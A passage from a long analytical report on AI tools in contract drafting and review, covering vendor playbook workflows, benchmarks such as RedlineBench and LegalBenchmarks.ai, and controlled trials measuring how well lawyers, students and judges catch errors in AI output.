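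A coherent contract can also assume the wrong country's law. One Harris Sliwoski client used AI to draft a confidentiality agreement with a Chinese manufacturer of a lighting product. The draft looked well informed because it mentioned the company chop, the seal Chinese companies use to sign, but nobody had confirmed the manufacturer's legal name in Chinese. The English text controlled, although enforcement would probably happen in China, and the remedies assumed American-style injunctions. The firm told the client not to pay for clause-by-clause repairs, because the deal needed a product development agreement instead. Checking each clause against a list of preferred terms would not have shown that the client had the wrong kind of contract.

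### How many errors lawyers leave in signed contracts

Lawyers made such errors long before language models. Spellbook ran its review software on 3,019 signed contracts that more than 500 companies filed with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission between 2005 and 2026. The software found 3,661 drafting issues, with at least one in 60% of the contracts. Most were minor, but it graded 94 as high-risk because they substantially changed the agreement's meaning to one party's disadvantage. That is about three high-risk issues per 100 contracts overall, but 15 per 100 in note purchase agreements, which lawyers often negotiate clause by clause under time pressure.

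Spellbook sells the software that found the errors, and its report recommends such software as the solution. The report calls its figures a floor because Spellbook used a cautious setting and ignored problems that depended on documents outside the filing. That holds only if the flags are correct, and the report gives no false alarm rate. If a random half of the flags were false alarms, the share of contracts with a real issue would fall from 60% to about 40%. An "issue" also includes wording that a careful lawyer would only want to reread. Spellbook names the companies with the fewest issues but not the ones in its worst examples, so outsiders cannot easily check those examples.

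Despite these reservations, the study is a useful human baseline. Most of the period it covers predates generative AI, and the number of issues per contract changed little: 1.15 in 2005–09, 0.98 in 2015–19 and 1.29 in 2020–24. Every contract had been drafted, negotiated and signed, so if even half of the 94 serious flags are right, lawyers on both sides missed a serious error in one or two of every hundred contracts.

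### From upload to signature

Vendors build their review steps around a playbook, an organisation's written list of preferred, acceptable and unacceptable contract terms. Someone must write this list before review begins, and their choices determine much of what the reviewing lawyer sees.

*Managing Playbooks*, a guide from the legal AI company Harvey, describes how each rule in a playbook can have a standard position, fallbacks and dealbreakers. For payment terms, these might be 30 days, 45 days and anything over 90. The playbook's manager also ticks a box if the contract must contain the clause. If the box is empty, the software does not mark the clause's absence as unacceptable, so the search for missing protections depends on which boxes the manager ticked beforehand.

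According to Thomson Reuters' *Create a playbook*, managers of the company's CoCounsel product can also set a less important clause to "Flag only major issues". The lawyer then gets no notice of smaller deviations from that clause, which reduces false alarms but also hides some real faults.

No playbook covers everything. GC AI, a competing product, has a feature called Smart Checks that lists contract provisions the playbook does not mention. This helps reviewers catch an unexpected clause from the other side, but not a protection that is missing from both the contract and the playbook.

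The lawyer opens the contract in Microsoft Word, picks a playbook and clicks "Run". Harvey's software looks for dealbreakers first. If it finds none, it labels a clause "Acceptable" when the closest match is the standard position, "Needs review" when the closest match is a fallback, and "Not acceptable" when neither fits. CoCounsel marks clauses as missing, acceptable or having issues, and sorts the issues into high risk, major and minor, as Thomson Reuters' *Use CoCounsel for Microsoft Word for contract review* explains.

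These labels show how far a clause departs from the playbook. They are easy to mistake for confidence scores, but they don't show how likely the software is to be wrong. A mistaken "Acceptable" is far more dangerous than a mistaken "Not acceptable", which a lawyer can check and dismiss in a few minutes. Harvey tells users that clauses marked "Acceptable" need no action, and the equivalent label in Workday's *Review documents with AI playbooks* is "No Issues Found", so a lawyer who follows the labels will not read those clauses.

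LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026), published by another vendor, describes how a mistaken pass can arise. General-purpose models often find a clause on the right topic without checking the number in it. When a rule has two conditions joined by "and", they may pass a clause that meets only one. They are also poor at confirming that a required statement is absent. LegalOn has an interest in reporting these weaknesses, but the pattern resembles Verma's finding that models accept a cited page because it is on the right topic.

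When the lawyer clicks a rule in Harvey, the software shows an explanation and suggested edits, which the lawyer can insert as tracked changes. It can also draft a comment justifying the edit. CoCounsel has a "Scroll to text" button that jumps to the clause in question, so the lawyer can quickly confirm that the clause reads as the software describes. The button does not take the lawyer to a definition 30 pages away that changes what the clause means. The software's explanation also deserves some suspicion, because the models in Verma's test often invented reasons for a wrong answer.

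Harvey's users mark each suggestion as reviewed, which moves it to a separate tab. Workday's users accept, reject or modify a suggestion, and can give a reason for rejecting it. In both systems, the record shows that someone clicked, but it is weak evidence that they read the clause.

Escalation relies on notes that the playbook's author wrote. In Harvey's example, the lawyer should push for 30 days and accept 45 only with a vice president's approval. CoCounsel displays escalation guidance similarly. The lawyer must read the note and act on it, but has no reason to look if the software has wrongly passed the clause.

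Harvey can export its summary to a spreadsheet and keeps earlier versions of each playbook, while Word's tracked changes preserve the edits. Together these might let an organisation work out later which rule applied and who changed what, but no log identifies an error that both the software and the lawyer missed. Chambers, a publisher of legal rankings, says one question organisations now face is whether they can reconstruct how decisions were "produced, reviewed, approved and escalated".

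In most of these workflows, a lawyer still decides whether the contract is ready. Dynamic Business' *The best AI contract review tools in 2026* (2026) reports that some platforms now approve compliant agreements with no human involved. Without a lawyer's check, the software's rate of mistaken approvals is the error rate of the whole process.

Neither Harvey's playbook guides nor Thomson Reuters' instructions give a catch rate for any of these steps. Harvey does publish figures for a separate feature that redacts personal data. It says the feature catches 95–99% of the information it should, and that 95–99% of what it removes is personal data. These figures can't be applied to contract review, because a person's name is much easier to define than an unfair indemnity, but vendors could report contract review results in the same form.

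### What vendors and outsiders have measured

Vendors have also published comparisons. For its *Contract Intelligence Benchmark*, Harvey hired attorneys to answer between 22 and 37 closed questions about each contract and compared their answers with its software's. Harvey's own staff settled the disagreements. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters had experienced attorneys assess CoCounsel on 50 complex tasks from its in-house benchmark. Both tests relied on the judgment of experienced lawyers, which gives them some credibility, but in each case the seller chose the questions.

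LegalOn's benchmark used a different procedure for its own product than for the general-purpose models. The product ran about 21 separate checks on each contract, while the other models had to apply all the guidelines in one pass. LegalOn's product came first in the 3,282 head-to-head comparisons, which a language model judged. But a lawyer could also put 21 separate questions to a general-purpose model, so the benchmark cannot show how much of the lead came from the product rather than from running the checks separately.

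People outside Harvey have tested models on its Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model must produce a finished piece of legal work from a folder of documents. The benchmark's main score gives no partial credit because, as LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* explains, a memo that catches eight of ten material risks in a deal is not 80% useful, since a missed risk could sink the transaction.

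Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* reports the latest results, from November 2026, on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first, meeting 96.3% of the individual criteria but satisfying all of them in only 27.1% of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports a similar gap from an earlier run with a different setup. The leading model in July, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the criteria but satisfied all of them in only 14.2% of tasks. Language models graded the output in both runs.

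The gap matters for anyone who relies on spot checks. If a draft meets 96.3% of the criteria and a partner checks five of them at random, the partner will find nothing wrong about 83% of the time, even though nearly three-quarters of the drafts have at least one fault.

Those 120 tasks cover many kinds of legal work. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) added 500 tasks on contracts alone. In one, the other side has returned a heavily negotiated services agreement with new demands. The model must accept the points where the parties have converged, negotiate others, reject a new right to terminate after a single bad month, and refer the choice of governing law to a human. Contract tasks look harder than the rest. Harvey reports that extra training raised one model's pass rate on them by 2 percentage points, a relative gain of 20%,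 which implies a rise from about 10% to about 12%.

RedlineBench, from the companies Crosby and micro1, examines a model's contract edits in more detail. Attorneys negotiated three simulated software deals over four rounds and wrote criteria for a good redline at each round. Four models then took the attorneys' place, and a panel of three language models scored the results. The last column of the table is the product of the previous two and estimates how much changed text a reviewer would have to read.

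| | Score, all rounds | Score, first round | Edits per task | Characters per edit | Changed text per task (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | – | – | 29.5 | 101 | about 3,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 27.0 | 510 | about 13,800 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 22.6% | 21.6 | 318 | about 6,900 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% | 15.1 | 518 | about 7,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% | 10.8 | 464 | about 5,000 |

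All four models did worst in the first round, when they had to decide which clauses needed changing. This was also the round in which the attorneys agreed most about what mattered. Opus 4.8 made about a third as many edits as the attorneys but changed more text, because models tend to replace whole paragraphs where a lawyer would alter a few words. As a result, the reviewer has more to read and is less likely to find the important issue.

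The models also accepted too many of the other side's edits. They met 80–99% of the criteria that called for accepting an edit, but only 6–50% of those that called for rejecting one. A lawyer reviewing a model's response to a redline should therefore check the edits it accepted most carefully. The vendor screens described above instead direct the lawyer to the clauses that the software flagged.

All four of these models now have stronger successors, which may do better. Clear instructions also help. Fujita, Naraki and colleagues tested models on Japanese corporate legal work in *LegalRikai* and found that vague instructions led to unnecessary edits.

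### Do lawyers or tools write better first drafts?

The best-known direct comparison of lawyers and AI tools in contract drafting dates from September 2025. LegalBenchmarks.ai, a volunteer network of legal and AI professionals, gave 30 drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers with ten years' experience on average. The tasks ranged from standard clauses to custom terms for unusual deals. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025) reports that 56.7% of the lawyers' drafts and 57% of the tools' drafts were reliable. The best lawyer scored 70%, and the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 73.3%.

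HumanSignal's *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark* describes how the benchmark scored drafts for reliability and usefulness. A reliable draft had to follow the instructions, get the facts right and apply the correct legal principles. Two language models judged each draft, and legal experts settled any disagreements between them. People only spot-checked the rest, so an error that both models missed would usually have gone undetected. Reviewers separately rated each draft's helpfulness, clarity and length to give a usefulness score out of nine.

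The human baseline of 56.7% comes from a small sample. The study scored 450 drafts, or 15 per task if they were evenly spread, and software wrote 13 or 14 of each 15. That leaves 30 to 60 human drafts, which gives the baseline a margin of error of roughly 12 to 18 points either way. The gap between the best tool and the best lawyer was one task in 30. The safest conclusion is that good tools and experienced lawyers were about equally reliable on routine drafting in 2025, and that drafts from both still needed review.

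The lawyers and the tools failed in different ways, and LawSites gives several examples. When a task called for a 10% penalty clause, every tool wrote 10% and one lawyer wrote 9%. In tasks with high legal risk, specialist legal tools included an explicit warning in 83% of drafts and general-purpose tools in 55%, while the lawyers included none. But only the human drafter copied a company's full details correctly from a screenshot. Lawyers were also better at understanding what the client wanted and at avoiding needless concessions.

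A 2026 study led by Julian Nyarko at Stanford Law School tested a different task, answering students' questions, and its results appear to favour the models more strongly. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, 16 professors wrote and answered 40 questions that contract law students might ask, then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons.

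This measures preference, and a professor can prefer the clearer of two answers even if it contains a mistake. The professors also flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of their colleagues' answers as potentially harmful to a student's learning. Those flags come closer to measuring error, but they are still opinions, and the study didn't involve drafting or reviewing contracts.

Expert opinion is an unreliable measure of legal work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, cites an experiment in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's marks agreed only moderately with the others', at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The survey also warns that language models used as judges tend to favour long answers. The Stanford researchers matched the length of the AI answers to the human ones, which guards against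 this. Contracts are even harder to judge. In Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, Nyarko observes that even academics disagree on what a good contract is.

### Can a weaker drafter still improve the draft?

If the best tool drafts more reliably than the average lawyer, it may seem odd to have the lawyer check its work. But a reviewer does not have to write a better contract from scratch. Suppose a share p of the tool's drafts are reliable. The reviewer repairs a share g of the bad drafts and spoils a share b of the good ones. After review, the share of reliable drafts is

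p(1 − b) + (1 − p)g.

This formula does not include the lawyer's own score as a drafter. Review raises reliability whenever g/b is greater than p/(1 − p), which is 2.75 for a tool that is reliable 73.3% of the time. A lawyer who repairs 30% of the bad drafts and spoils 5% of the good ones raises that tool's reliability to 77.6%. If the same lawyer spoils 15% of the good ones, reliability falls to 70.3%.

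The more reliable the drafting tool, the larger the share of bad drafts a reviewer must repair to make up for the good ones they spoil. At 95% reliability, there are 19 good drafts for every bad one, so a lawyer who spoils 2% of the good drafts must repair at least 38% of the bad ones to break even. Needlessly rewording sound clauses, which many lawyers regard as part of the job, then becomes a serious problem.

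The LegalBenchmarks.ai results suggest that g can be reasonably high for some faults. Every tool got the company's details wrong in the screenshot task, and a lawyer who compared the draft with the screenshot would have fixed them. A lawyer who knows the client can also undo a concession the client never wanted. But g is probably low for unenforceable clauses, since the lawyers raised no warnings about legal risk in their own drafts. A reviewer like them might even delete a correct warning as clutter.

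When lawyers worked with the tools, 61.5% of their drafts were reliable, according to Artificial Lawyer. That is a higher rate than lawyers or the average tool achieved alone, but well below the best tool's rate. Some of the lawyers may have used weaker tools or made good drafts worse.

Skill at drafting is also a poor guide to skill at reviewing, at least in software. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) presents a small model for Japanese law that scored 0.829 out of 1 for drafting contracts from a list of agreed terms. When reviewing a clause from the other side, it found only 24% of the points on an expert checklist. The size of the gap means little because the two scores measure different things, but extra training on contracts had improved the model's drafting without improving its reviewing.

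The strongest evidence that lawyers and drafting tools can work well together comes from patents rather than contracts. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by the MIT economist David Autor and six Google researchers. It enrolled 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms, and 91 of the lawyers finished. Independent attorneys scored the work without knowing who had used AI. Access to the drafting assistant raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, which would move a median draft to about the 65th percentile.

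The experiment also tested the lawyers' judgment without the tool, and mostly the experienced ones improved. That is awkward for firms that use junior lawyers as reviewers. Juniors have traditionally learned to judge contracts by drafting them and having a senior lawyer heavily correct their work. If the tool now writes the first draft, firms may have to train reviewers another way.

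## What controlled trials show about reviewers' accuracy

The patent experiment scored finished drafts, so it cannot show how many errors the lawyers caught while drafting. Measuring a catch rate requires documents with known faults. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this than most legal research has. Law students reviewed real court files, some with legal defects, and the study compared students who had a language model's advice with students who did not.

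A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. The study covers suits by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid accounts from lenders. When no defendant is there to point out a missing document, court staff are usually the only people who check whether the claim meets California's legal requirements.

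The trial therefore differs from a lawyer's review of a model's brief. The files were ordinary court papers, and the model's output was advice about each file. Some of the advice was wrong, and the students had to decide when to follow it.

### An assistant that finds its quotations first

The researchers built the tool, called the Default Assistant, with judges and research attorneys from the Los Angeles court. It checks seven requirements, most of which break down into smaller questions. For example, the complaint must state the date of the debtor's last payment, a sworn declaration must support that date, and the plaintiff must have sued within four years of it. The tool answers each question in five steps:

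1. Software converts the scanned file, which averages about 55 pages, into text and stores each page separately.
2. A search retrieves the four or ten pages most relevant to the question.
3. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables that bear on the answer.
4. Text-matching software looks for each of these in the original file. It discards any it cannot find and replaces the rest with wording copied directly from the file.
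5. The model writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and a short explanation, using only the evidence that survived.

A model that reaches its conclusion before choosing a quotation can pick one that only seems to support it. In this design, no invented quotation should remain after the fourth step. The model can still misread a real quotation or miss the relevant page, so the reviewer can click a citation to see the passage highlighted in the original document.

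### How the trial worked

The 66 students each attended a four-hour session that began with 80 minutes of training. A research attorney from the court helped design the training, which included practice on acceptable and unacceptable cases. The researchers then randomly assigned students to work with or without the assistant and put the two groups in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with at most ten minutes for each. Both groups had the same checklist and files.

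The comparison uses 204 case reviews from each group. (Twelve cases for each of 66 students would come to 792 reviews, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

Three trained research assistants, also law students, created the answer key by independently reviewing every case, taking 14 minutes per case on average. The majority answer counted as correct. The assistants sometimes disagreed on five of the seven requirements, with agreement between 88% and 97%. The answer key is therefore probably wrong in places, which makes both groups look a little less accurate than they were.

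### What the students caught

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%. They were also 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. Their confidence hardly changed.

The table shows how many defects each group found. The counts and the last row are calculated from the percentages Worledge and colleagues report. The other two requirements had no defects in the sample.

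| Requirement | Defects | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Precision without AI | Precision with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and suit filed in time | 32 | 29 (91%) | 31 (97%) | 41% | 57% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 (68%) | 12 (63%) | 34% | 57% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 (61%) | 17 (94%) | 46% | 49% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 (79%) | 12 (86%) | 30% | 57% |
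| Chain of title (who has owned the debt) | 6 | 3 (50%) | 3 (50%) | 12% | 21% |
| **All five** | **89** | **67 (75%)** | **75 (84%)** | **34%** | **52%** |

The assistant did not help students catch more defects in the debtor's address or the chain of title. Each category had so few defects that a change of one or two means very little. The only large improvement was in checking whether the amount requested matched the complaint. Worledge and colleagues describe that change as a difference of one or two cases, but the percentages imply six reviews. This may be because more than one student sometimes reviewed the same case. If so, the improvement rests on very few cases.

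Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, so the catch rate rose much less than readers might expect from the headline result. Across these five requirements, students without the assistant missed 22 defects and wrongly rejected about 128 items that were in order. Students with the assistant missed 14 and wrongly rejected about 70. That is about 66 fewer errors, about 58 of them false alarms. For the debtor's address, total errors fell by nearly half, but the number of missed defects rose by one.

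Fewer false alarms save a court work and spare plaintiffs delay, but a defendant who never appeared depends on the court to find the defects. Eleven of the reviewed files contained a defect that ruled out any judgment, such as a claim brought too late. Students without the assistant rejected eight of these files, and students with it rejected nine.

When the ten minutes ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied, so a slow reviewer could miss a defect without looking for it. This may have helped the assisted group, but the effect was probably small, because the reported saving implies that students without the assistant took about 49 seconds per requirement, or just under six minutes for all seven.

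### What they did when the advice was wrong

On its own, the assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. At those rates, roughly 100 of its 1,428 recommendations in the comparison would have been wrong.

Worledge and colleagues counted over-reliance only where an assisted student accepted a wrong recommendation and an unassisted student had answered correctly on the same case. Counting every wrong recommendation that students accepted would overstate over-reliance, since some of the questions were hard and students might have got them wrong anyway.

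By this measure, over-reliance affected only a few cases for each requirement, but it appeared across the requirements. The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more from following good advice than they lost by following bad advice. Because the comparison is between different people, any single instance may only mean that one student was less careful than another, so the general pattern is better evidence than the individual cases.

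Averaged over the seven requirements, students working alone were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone about 93%, and students with the assistant about 94%. Using the assistant improved the students' accuracy by about five points. The students' review added about one point to the assistant's accuracy, a difference that is not statistically significant. On whether the amount requested matched the complaint, the assistant alone scored higher than the students who used it.

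Students can correct most of a tool's mistakes and still add so little because they also override good advice. About 90 errors remained in the assisted group's answers. If students corrected more than half of the 100 or so wrong recommendations, fewer than about 50 of the remaining errors came from accepting bad advice. In the other 40 or so, students must have overruled correct advice. Reviewers who spoil good drafts make the same mistake, but here the researchers could count it.

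The assistant helped most when reviewers would otherwise have had to search many pages for a single fact. Errors in the last payment date, the balance and the debtor's address fell by 47% to 62%. A reviewer can confirm such a fact much faster than find it, and the highlighted quotation shortens the check further. Checking a chain of title takes more reasoning, and the time saving on that task was smaller and not statistically significant.

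### How the court's own reviewers did

Worledge and colleagues also audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented any judgment. The plaintiff should have received less money in 10% of the cases, and should have had to correct the papers first in 32%. The court sends as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment to its staff each year, so a 4% error rate would mean more than a thousand mistaken judgments.

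Their figures also include a rough catch rate for real legal reviewers. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects that called for rejection, and the court rejected none of those six. Six is a very small sample, and a court with a true catch rate of 39% would still miss all six about one time in twenty. Even so, the result makes a catch rate as high as the students' very unlikely.

The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, as estimated from caseload and staffing. In that time they must check more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages, which leaves less than five seconds a page. The students had up to ten minutes and an explicit checklist, which is not standard at the court, but the court's attorneys often have months of experience and feedback from judges. Time and the checklist probably explain much of the gap, though we can't measure how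 much from this trial because it did not vary either.

Part of the gap may also reflect disagreement about the law rather than carelessness. Several of the court's judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules for these cases, which suggests that some requirements are open to interpretation.

The audit suggests that a review process is risky if it relies on reviewers' qualifications alone. Students new to the task caught most of the defects when they had time and a list, while qualified staff who had neither appear to have caught few. The researchers are now planning a year-long study inside the court, which would also test whether reviewers come to trust the assistant too much or too little after months of use.

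### Trials that grade the finished work

Most other trials test whether lawyers, or students standing in for them, produce better work with AI. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) ran the first such trial with a language model, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. In the summer of 2023, 60 Minnesota law students completed four tasks, including drafting a contract, with or without GPT-4. With GPT-4, the change in average quality ranged from −0.07 to +0.24 on a four-point grading scale, and the time taken fell by 12% to 32%.

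Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested two ways of helping 206 law students read legal complaints. When software highlighted the important passages, students finished 30% sooner with no measured loss of quality. According to Worledge and colleagues, AI-written summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting directs readers to the original words, as the Default Assistant's citations do, whereas a summary can leave them unsure whether to check the original too.

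Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools. Vincent AI is a retrieval tool then owned by the legal research company vLex, and OpenAI's o1-preview is an early reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem before it answers. Upper-level students at Minnesota and Michigan completed six assignments of the kind a junior associate might receive. Each student did two with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI, and graders scored the results without knowing which tool, if any, the student had used. Schwarcz and colleagues disclose that OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access but did not fund the study.

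The number of students differs between versions of the paper. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reported 127 for the working paper of March 2025. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, by Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the version published in 2026.

Both o1-preview and Vincent improved the overall quality of four of the six assignments. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) put the gains at roughly 10% to 28% for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent. The improvements were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments.

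Accuracy barely changed, except in the analysis of a complaint, where all the relevant facts were in one document and o1-preview improved it. Vincent AI made one assignment less accurate. The next reviewer would usually get a smoother draft that needed just as much checking.

Neither tool improved the one contract in the set, a non-disclosure agreement. Needham (2025) notes in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* that the gains were concentrated in litigation work. One short contract is too little evidence to judge how useful AI is for contracts in general, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings about briefs and memos apply to contracts.

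Of this trial's results, the hallucination counts bear most directly on review. In the working paper, graders found 3 hallucinations in the assignments students completed with Vincent, 11 in those completed with o1-preview, and 4 in those completed without AI. Each count would cover 254 pieces of work if every student had completed all six tasks. The published abstract gives no counts but reports that Vincent avoided adding hallucinations.

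These errors remained in the work that trained students handed in after using the tools. Nobody counted how many errors the tools originally produced, so 11 remaining errors could mean that students caught 90% of 110 or none of 11. The counts are also too small to rank the tools with much confidence. If the two conditions were equal, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time, and more often if hallucinations tended to cluster in the same pieces of work.

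### AI at the start of a task and at the end

Minnesota professors Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz published a trial in April 2026 that separated drafting from revising. It addressed a common worry that junior lawyers who use a model instead of reading the sources themselves may not understand the law well enough to apply it or to judge the model's output.

About 100 second- and third-year students took part. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, all four tasks concerned restrictions on personal property that bind later owners.

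| Task | Time limit | AI for the first group | AI for the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine five sources into one statement of the rule | 75 minutes | Yes | No |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No | No |
| Write a memo applying the rule to new facts | 60 minutes | No | No |
| Revise that memo | 20 minutes | Yes | Yes |

The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. On the first task, students who used it did 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The researchers had predicted that these students would do worse on the third task, when nobody had AI, but they did better.

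In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explained that students with AI had written better statements of the rule, and that their later advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of those statements. The students could also consult their own first memo during the third task, so part of the benefit may have come from having better notes. Either way, the result offers some reassurance about using AI to prepare for review. But the researchers had told the students to read the sources, check the output against them and ask follow-up questions, and a lawyer who skips those steps can't count on the same benefit.

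The revision task is closer to review. Each student started with a memo written without AI, asked Gemini to help improve it, and had 20 minutes to decide which changes to keep. Weak memos tended to improve, but strong ones often got slightly worse.

Schwarcz speculates that tired students working under time pressure deferred too much to the model. A model can change wording in ways that make a precise statement vague, and writers easily miss this because they already know what they meant. Students who had written good memos had more to lose from such changes because their wording was more precise.

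Chance could also explain some of the change in scores. A memo's score reflects its quality and some luck, such as a generous grader. The memos with the highest scores probably had more good luck than most, so their scores would tend to fall at the second grading even if the revisions changed nothing. Low scores would tend to rise for the same reason. Because every student had AI for the revision, the trial can't cleanly separate this effect from harm done by the model.

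Some of the decline may still be real, and Schwarcz's account matches what happens when lawyers accept tracked changes in a hurry. Earlier evidence on strong performers is mixed. Schwarcz recalls that GPT-4 also hurt the best students in an earlier study, but that o1-preview and Vincent helped strong and weak students alike. Revising a finished memo at the end of a long session may be especially risky, however capable the model is. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports Schwarcz's advice to limit AI use when tired or on a tight deadline, and lawyers preparing a filing are often both.

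### A field experiment with judges

The largest trial of AI in legal work studied practicing judges doing real work. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with Pakistan's judiciary and 1,559 trial judges, about half of those in the country. They built JudgeGPT, an assistant that retrieves Pakistani statutes and court rulings, and randomly assigned the judges to three groups. One group received the tool and training in how to use it, another received the tool and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

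Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases, an estimated 1,848 more a year (6.3%) for a district with a typical share of such judges. Because faster work is often less careful, the researchers also checked whether decisions got worse. Appeals fell slightly. The judges' written opinions were no less readable and scored slightly better on an expert-validated quality assessment by a language model.

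None of these measures is a count of errors. A losing party appeals if it decides that an appeal is worth the money and the wait, and it may never notice that the judge misread a precedent. An opinion that relies on a misrepresented case can still be readable. The results make a large decline in quality unlikely, but they would probably not reveal a small increase in legal mistakes.

How the judges used the tool may be more useful for designing review. Training specific to JudgeGPT led judges to use it about four times as much as the general course did, and shifted their use away from open-ended legal questions and towards improving and summarising text. A judge can check a summary against the document already on the desk, but has to redo the research to be sure of an answer about what the law is. The training therefore reduced the amount of difficult checking the judges had to do, which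 may be easier than making them better at it.

### The missing measurement

Williams argues that the risk of a faulty tool depends on how often it fails, how serious the failure is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. He says existing legal studies measure only how often tools fail. That was a fair description of research on generated legal text in July 2026, although the Stanford trial partly measured how likely someone is to catch a failure in one narrow task.

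A firm can't fill the gap from its own records either. Some New York guidance tells legal aid organisations to track the share of AI output that reviewers accept on first reading. Williams points out that this share may be high because the tool is reliable or because the reviewer is lenient. Someone has to know which outputs were wrong to tell which explanation is correct.

Another weakness is that, apart from the Pakistani judges, everyone in the trials above was a law student. Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that a trial needs at least about 100 participants and that paying 100 lawyers for three hours is hard to afford. At an illustrative $300 an hour, that would cost $90,000. The Stanford students each received a $100 gift card and dinner. Schwarcz expects senior lawyers to get more out of AI than juniors because much of their job is already judging other people's drafts,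 but he has not been able to test this.

The studies that use practising lawyers have other limits. Worledge and colleagues mention one by Tan and colleagues in which four software lawyers used a specialised model to check the licence terms of datasets. The lawyers saved a good deal of time, but the study did not quantify any change in accuracy. The Law Society Gazette's *Bots beat briefs in spotting contract loopholes* reports that, in a contest held before ChatGPT, experienced American lawyers found 85% of the gaps in a contract in 92 minutes, and software found 94% in 26 seconds. The lawyers were not deciding whether to trust a model's draft, and the article gives no false alarm rate for the lawyers or the software.

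Researchers in medicine have run the missing kind of experiment. They planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and gave the messages to physicians to review. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of software that checks clinical notes, reports that the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They were about equally poor at catching false statements and omissions, whereas the software in that study was especially poor at noticing omissions.

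That catch rate is far below the 75% to 84% in the Stanford trial, but the law students in that trial had a list of exactly what to verify and a file to check it against, while a physician reading a draft reply presumably had neither. The difference therefore does not show that law students are better reviewers than doctors. A lawyer reading a model's brief has less help than the students but more than the physician, with citations to check but no list of what is missing.

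Researchers could run a comparable trial in law by planting known errors in model-drafted briefs and contracts, asking practising lawyers to review them under normal deadlines, and recording both the errors they find and the sound passages they change. If lawyers catch about 80% of the errors, 250 planted errors, or five each for 50 lawyers, would be enough to estimate that rate to within about five percentage points. The margin would be wider if some lawyers were much more careful than others. A supervising partner would most want to know the separate rates for invented cases, misread cases and missing clauses, but estimating those would require more errors of each type.

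## Why reviewers miss errors

Explanations for missed errors rest mostly on experiments with students and paid online participants, plus a little evidence from lawyers. To stop an error, a reviewer has to suspect that a passage may be wrong, check it successfully and act on the result. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) classified 18 studies of how people handle AI advice, none of them set in a law firm or a court. Nearly all of the studies measured whether people relied on the advice, but only two examined whether they suspected an error and six whether they checked the advice.

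### Automation bias and confident prose

Automation bias is easiest to see when the machine's advice is useless. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a simulation of drone warfare in which people sorted images into civilians and enemy combatants, then chose whether to fire a missile. A robot gave random feedback on each judgment. The participants' first answers were mostly right, but they reversed most of the answers that the robot contradicted. A lawyer who opens a model's finished draft usually has not formed a view first, whereas these participants had.

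People may keep relying on a system even after it obviously malfunctions. Stetson University (2026), in a piece on AI for lawyers, quotes a researcher whose participants played a business simulation with a faulty support system. The participants could clearly notice the system's error but kept relying on it.

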